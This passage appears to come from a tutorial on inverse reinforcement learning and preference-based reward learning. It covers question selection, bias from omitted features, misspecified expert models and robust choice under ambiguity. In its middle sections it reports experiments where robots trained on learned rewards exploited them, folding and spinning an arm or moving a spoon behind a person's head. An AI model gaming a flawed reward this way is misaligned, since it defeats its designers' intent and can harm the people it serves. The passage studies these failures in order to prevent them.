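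With the set-cover method, the average loss in the held-out environments was zero in the gridworlds and close to zero in the lava grids. The random baseline did worse with every kind of feedback. The set-cover method also covered the whole list of inequalities, because it is designed to run until it does. Stops were the weakest kind of feedback. In a map of all 50 lava environments, they left an average loss of 0.188, while the other three kinds left none.

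The next table shows the average number of environments that each method used.

| Feedback | Gridworld, set cover | Gridworld, random | Lava, set cover | Lava, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The random baseline did worse despite using slightly more environments in every case, so the set-cover method's advantage came from which environments and questions it chose. The budgets were probably small, at roughly 5 to 19 answers judging by the baseline's counts, and a random selection of that size can easily miss an important direction.

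This happened with comparisons in the lava grids. When the researchers chose answers at random, stops led to a lower loss than comparisons, even though a stop is normally less informative. People stop a robot when it is about to enter lava, so most stops concerned lava, the feature with by far the largest weight. Randomly chosen pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons revealed nothing about its weight. If 5% of trajectories touch lava, for example, fewer than one random pair in ten will contain one trajectory that touches it and one that doesn't.

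We can avoid this by choosing pairs that differ in each feature we care about. If the person chooses noisily, the other features should also offset the difference, as the $20 toll offset the 50 minutes that the road saved. For example, we could pair a short route that crosses one lava cell with a long detour.

The set-cover method can't choose questions for someone trying to find unknown weights, because it assumes a teacher who already knows them. The teacher uses the true weights to work out how each question will be answered, and therefore which inequality the answer will provide. This suits an engineer who knows the reward and wants to convey it to a robot with few examples. For everyone else, the results show how much a good choice of questions could achieve. A learner who doesn't know the weights has to rely on an estimate, as Villin and colleagues do, or average over many plausible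 weights, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do.

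## Checking the recovered weights

Weights can be badly wrong even when the features pass the rank test and the standard errors are small. Both calculations assume that we recorded every feature the expert cares about and that our model of how the expert chooses is right. We have to check those assumptions separately, and then work out whether the remaining error matters for how we plan to use the weights.

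### Features we left out

Suppose the reward has two features, each with a weight of 1, but we recorded only the first. Across the menus, the differences in each feature have mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If β = 1 and we fit the log-odds by least squares on the first feature alone, we get a weight of

θ₁ + θ₂ × Cov(δ₁, δ₂) / Var(δ₁) = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8

Suppose two standardized features each have a true weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and we leave the second out of the fit. When the first feature rises by 1, the second rises by 0.8 on average, so the weight we recover for the first is 1.8. If the correlation is −0.8, we recover 0.2. If the omitted weight is also 2 instead of 1, we recover −0.6 and wrongly conclude that the expert dislikes the first feature. Similarly, if fast roads tend to be smooth and we don't record smoothness, our weight on time includes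 the driver's taste for smooth roads.

More data won't help, because the estimate converges to 1.8. The fit will still look good. If the differences are normally distributed, a weight of 1.8 accounts for 90% of the variance in the log-odds and identifies the better option on 90% of menus. But where the correlation is −0.8, it identifies the better option on only 60% of menus, and its mean squared error in the log-odds is 2.92, about seven times the error from predicting 50–50 for every choice.

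If each menu appears only once, we can't calculate log-odds to fit, so we use logistic regression on the individual choices. The part of the omitted feature that the recorded one doesn't predict then acts as extra noise and pulls the estimated weight towards zero. In this example we would get about 1.7 instead of 1.8. If the two features were uncorrelated, we would get about 0.86 instead of 1, although the ratios between the weights on recorded features would barely change.

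Repeated menus make an omission easier to spot. Here, the log-odds scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.6. If we see each menu 100 times, sampling error in the log-odds is about 0.2 when the options are evenly matched, so the misfit is obvious. We can't tell from it what is missing, however. If we see each menu once, the same misfit looks like ordinary noise in the expert's choices.

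We can also fit the weights separately in each environment. If a weight comes out as 1.8 in one and 0.2 in another, this suggests that an unrecorded feature correlates differently with the recorded one in each environment. Pooling equal amounts of data from both would give the true weight, 1, because the two correlations cancel. Varied environments can therefore reduce the bias from unrecorded features. No diversity score measures this benefit, because H contains only recorded features.

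### Experiments with correlated features

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case with a simulated robot arm and two cubes. The arm was always supposed to handle the larger cube. During training, the larger cube had the same colour throughout each task, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. The table shows how often a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons ranked new pairs correctly.

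| Task | State data, same colours | State data, swapped | Images, same colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 99% | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 100% | 83% | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 87% | 100% | 5% |

An accuracy well below 50% means the model mostly followed colour. If we listed size and colour as features, this data would fail the rank test, so how credit is split between them depends on the model and the training procedure. That may be why the results vary so much from task to task.

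Increasing comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the models that learned from comparisons alone. Training one model on several tasks, some with a large red cube and others with a large blue one, raised accuracy on Pick (from state data) from 54% to 60% with two tasks and 71% with four. The correlation is much weaker in the pooled data, but the model also receives a description of the task, so it can still learn to prefer red in one task and blue in another.

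Giving a reason with each comparison, here that the cube is larger, helped more. Hwang and colleagues' method turns the reason into a direction in the space where the model represents trajectories. It then trains the model to explain the preference using only the part of each trajectory's representation along that direction. The more successful version also penalises any difference in the rest. With two tasks, accuracy on Pick rose to 82%, and it was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. The reason supplies the direction that the comparisons lack. But a program generated these reasons, which were always right, and people's reasons may not be.

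Weaker correlations can also cause problems. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural-network reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks. The inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward. They then trained one robot policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

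| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward was higher for the poor policy than for the good one in all three tasks, so the fault was in the reward rather than the policy training. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the robot could earn a high learned reward by moving far faster than in any training example. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds improved performance almost in proportion to the number removed.

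Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in the feeding task, because the problem came from a relevant one, the spoon's signed distance to the mouth. In most of the training data, the spoon approached from in front of the face, where a smaller signed distance also meant a smaller actual distance. The model therefore learned to reward a low signed distance. Signed distance is lowest behind the person's head, so the robot moved the spoon there.

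A separate feeding experiment tested the effect of omitting a feature. When the reward model's inputs excluded the food, the robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, even though its inputs also excluded the food. The reward model gave extra weight to the spoon's distance from the mouth and to some irrelevant inputs, so the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

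Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. This is a good reason not to rely on accuracy on new comparisons from the same source, although these models were neural networks, and a weighted sum of well-chosen features would probably have avoided some of the failures.

### When the expert doesn't follow the model

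People don't choose exactly as the softmax model predicts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely right, so we need to know how much error inference can tolerate. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how an expert's policy can differ from a standard model without leading us to false conclusions about the reward. The conditions cover an expert who always takes a best option, the noisy expert we have used, and a variant that applies the softmax to the Q-values of a perfectly optimal agent. They hold for any algorithm that assumes one of these models, so they still apply if we change only the fitting method.

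The fit may not reveal an error in the model. In the taxi driver example, the features are being in R and moving, their true weights are 1 and −1, and the true discount factor is 0.9. The table shows the weights we would recover from the driver's exact policy if we assumed other discount factors.

| Assumed γ | Weight on being in R | Weight on moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.26 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | −1 |
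| 0.9 | 1.00 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | −1 |

All four rows reproduce the driver's behaviour perfectly, because there are as many unknowns as equations. A less patient driver would have to like R more to move there as often.

A change in the environment can reveal the mistake. Suppose roadworks make half of all attempted moves fail, and the driver knows this. The driver now tries to move in 56% of the periods that start at L, but we would predict 47% using the weights from the table and an assumed γ of 0.5. After 500 such periods, that gap is about four standard errors. If we refitted the weights during the roadworks, still assuming γ = 0.5, the weight on being in R would be 3.2 instead of 2.26.

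We can also be wrong about which options the expert considers. If our driver has never heard of the coast road, the only scenic route, we never see them take it. With the other weights fixed, the fit then keeps improving as we lower the scenery weight, and we conclude that the driver strongly dislikes scenery. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who showed that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic. They also cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

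The guarantee of Villin and colleagues, which adds a term for the expert's own loss, covers only some of these cases. They assume that one set of weights, close to the true ones, explains the expert's choices in every environment. A wrong temperature can fit this description. If we assume a temperature of β and the true one is β_E, the expert's loss is at most

(β/β_E − 1)² × θᵀHθ

in the environment where θᵀHθ is largest. For the commute at β = 1, θᵀHθ is the variance of the reward across the driver's routes, which is 0.15. If the true temperature is 0.8, the relative error is 0.25 and the bound is about 0.009 per morning.

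The wrong discount factor falls outside the guarantee, because no single set of weights explained the driver's choices both before and during the roadworks. The guarantee also defines "close" very strictly, with a permitted distance that shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of steps. For the 100-step trajectories and temperature of 0.05 in Villin and colleagues' experiments, that distance is about 0.000005. The formula shows how the loss grows, but it doesn't guarantee that a realistic human error is harmless.

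### Which errors matter

Even when the model is right, the same weights can be accurate enough for one purpose but not for another. In the earlier example, where two features have a correlation of 0.99, suppose we have 1,000 choices and both true weights are 0.1.

| Difference between two new options | True log-odds | Standard error | 95% range for the predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.06 | 52% to 58% |
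| (1, −1) | 0 | 0.89 | 15% to 85% |

The typical error depends on how the features vary in the choices we want to predict. If future menus resemble the old ones, the root-mean-square error in the predicted log-odds is about 0.09. If the two features vary just as much but independently of each other, the error is 0.63.

The error is often worst when we use the weights to search for the best option. Suppose the estimate for the difference (1, −1) is too high by one standard error, so the weights come out as (0.55, −0.35). A robot that can choose any feature vector of length 1 picks (0.84, −0.54). It predicts a reward of 0.65 but earns only 0.03, while the best available option would have earned 0.14. Searching for a high predicted reward leads the robot to an option whose reward we overestimate, as happened with the spinning arm.

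A single distance between the true and recovered rewards can therefore be misleading. Skalse and Abate object to using Euclidean distance, because two rewards can be close together and still differ greatly in effect, or be far apart and have similar effects. Tien and colleagues used a more careful measure called EPIC, which averages over a chosen set of states and actions. They found that rewards learned from noisy comparisons were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect comparisons over the training data, but further from it over the states that the trained robots went on to visit.

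### What to report

Someone who uses weights they didn't fit themselves needs enough information to judge whether the weights suit a new purpose. Suppose, for example, we watched the driver choose at both the bridge and the bypass on 1,000 mornings, and no toll road was more scenic than the free road beside it.

1. **Null directions, in words.** "We can't say how much the driver values scenery, because the options never differed in it." This is much harder to misread than a weight of zero, or than whatever value the software left there.
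2. **Intervals by direction.** The 95% intervals are −0.20 ± 0.025 for a minute and −0.50 ± 0.063 for a dollar. The value of time is $24 ± $1.20 an hour, which is a smaller relative error than for either weight, because the errors in the two weights partly cancel in the ratio. Anyone who had only the separate intervals couldn't work this out, so we should report the full covariance matrix or the combinations that people are likely to need.
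3. **The diversity score and its units.** The log-determinant of H is 17.5 with time in minutes and tolls in dollars, and 9.3 with time in hours. We should also say which null directions we removed before computing it.
4. **The assumed temperature and the rest of the expert model.** Here we fixed β at 1. The report should also give the discount factor, the options we assumed the driver knew about, and any prior or penalty on the weights.
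5. **Features we suspect but didn't measure.** For each one, we can multiply a plausible weight by the amount the feature changes, on average, per unit of the recorded feature. The result is a rough size for the bias.
6. **Results in held-out environments.** We should give the predicted and observed frequencies, with the number of choices behind them.

The held-out options have to test the directions in which the weights are still uncertain. The tunnel would be a poor test because it offers the same trade-off as the bridge. A road that saves 5 minutes for $4 would be a better one. If the true weights are −0.2 per minute and −0.5 per dollar, the driver should take that road on about 27% of mornings.

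We should also test the options that score highest under the recovered weights. If we plan to train a robot on the weights, we can find the policy that scores highest and ask the expert to compare it with one already known to be good. Tien and colleagues could make this comparison by computer because they knew the true reward, and they found failures that were not apparent from the 97% accuracy.

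### Choosing under the remaining ambiguity

Sometimes we have to act before we can remove every null direction. Most methods pick one reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping all the rewards that fit, called the feasible set, and making the choice whose worst possible loss over that set is smallest. For a prediction, the loss might be the size of the error, and for a plan, it might be the reward lost by not following the best policy.

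When the task is to predict how much better one option is than another, the method is simple.

1. Find the smallest difference in value, m, that any reward in the set allows.
2. Find the largest, M.
3. Predict the midpoint, (M + m)/2. The error is then at most (M − m)/2.

We can apply this to the bypass using only data from the bridge and the tunnel. With enough data, we can infer from those choices that the weights are (−0.2, −0.5) plus some multiple k of (1, 2). We need a limit on k to get a finite answer, so suppose we're sure that the driver doesn't enjoy delay and that the weight on a minute is at least −0.5. Then k is between −0.3 and 0.2.

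The gain from taking the bypass is 1 − 6k, so it lies between −0.2 and 2.8. We predict 1.3, with an error of at most 1.5. The true gain is 1.0. If we had picked an arbitrary reward from the set, the error could have been as large as 3.0.

Some questions have a precise answer despite the ambiguity. A toll road that saves 30 minutes for $15 has a gain of −1.5 for every k, so the worst-case error is zero.

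Choosing a road is also easier than predicting the gain. If we take the bypass, we lose at most 0.2 compared with the better of the two roads, but if we stay on the free road, we could lose 2.8. So we should take the bypass, although we can't be sure that it's better.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method on a simulated three-lane road with three kinds of object. A person, Alice, assigns the objects values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner doesn't know these values and has to estimate how much she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. It has six pieces of feedback from her, including demonstrations and comparisons. The rewards that fit this feedback allow any difference between −0.62 and 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.20, which is off by at most 0.82. The true difference is 0.39. Choosing an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could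 have given an error of up to 1.64. The robust answer still doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers, because the range includes zero.

The same principle can select a reward instead of a prediction, but that reward may not fit the data. If the only candidates left are the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the point with the smallest worst-case distance to them is (0.5, 0.5), which is not a candidate. It would be wrong to present such a reward as what the expert wants.

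An alternative is to choose the simplest reward that fits. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, do this for rewards that may change over time. One of their methods finds the reward that changes the fewest times, and another looks for one that needs few features. If the expert's reward really is that simple, this can be far more accurate than a worst-case choice. If it isn't, we still get a single reward, with no sign that others fit equally well. Shehab and colleagues note that researchers don't generally agree on how to choose among the rewards that fit.

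None of these methods reduces the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli say that when the worst-case loss is too large, we need either more feedback or a weaker guarantee. For example, if we want to forecast how often the driver will use the bypass, the range of gains above corresponds, with β = 1, to anything from 45% to 94% of mornings, which is too wide for planning a toll booth. Watching 100 mornings at the bypass itself would typically narrow this to between about 64% and 81%. But if we only want to choose a road for the driver, a wrong choice loses at most 0.2 per morning, so the extra data may not be worth collecting.

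The most useful next question is one where the two extreme rewards, here (0, −0.1) and (−0.5, −1.1), give very different predictions.

New data is also the only remedy when the true reward isn't in the feasible set. An omitted feature or a wrong model of the expert can exclude it, and the worst-case guarantee then no longer applies. If no reward fits all the feedback, we at least know that something is wrong. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm also lets us widen the set by allowing the expert to fall short of the best policy by a fixed amount, but this increases the worst-case error.

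How we collect the new data matters. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns of confounding when people's goals influence both the questions they pose to a system and the feedback they give on its answers. It argues for using targeted interventions to control such hidden factors, rather than collecting data passively. Driving data has the same problem if people who hate tolls choose to live where there are none. We would then mostly record toll choices by people who don't much mind paying, and underestimate how much the average driver dislikes tolls. Offering the same toll road to a random sample of drivers would avoid this.
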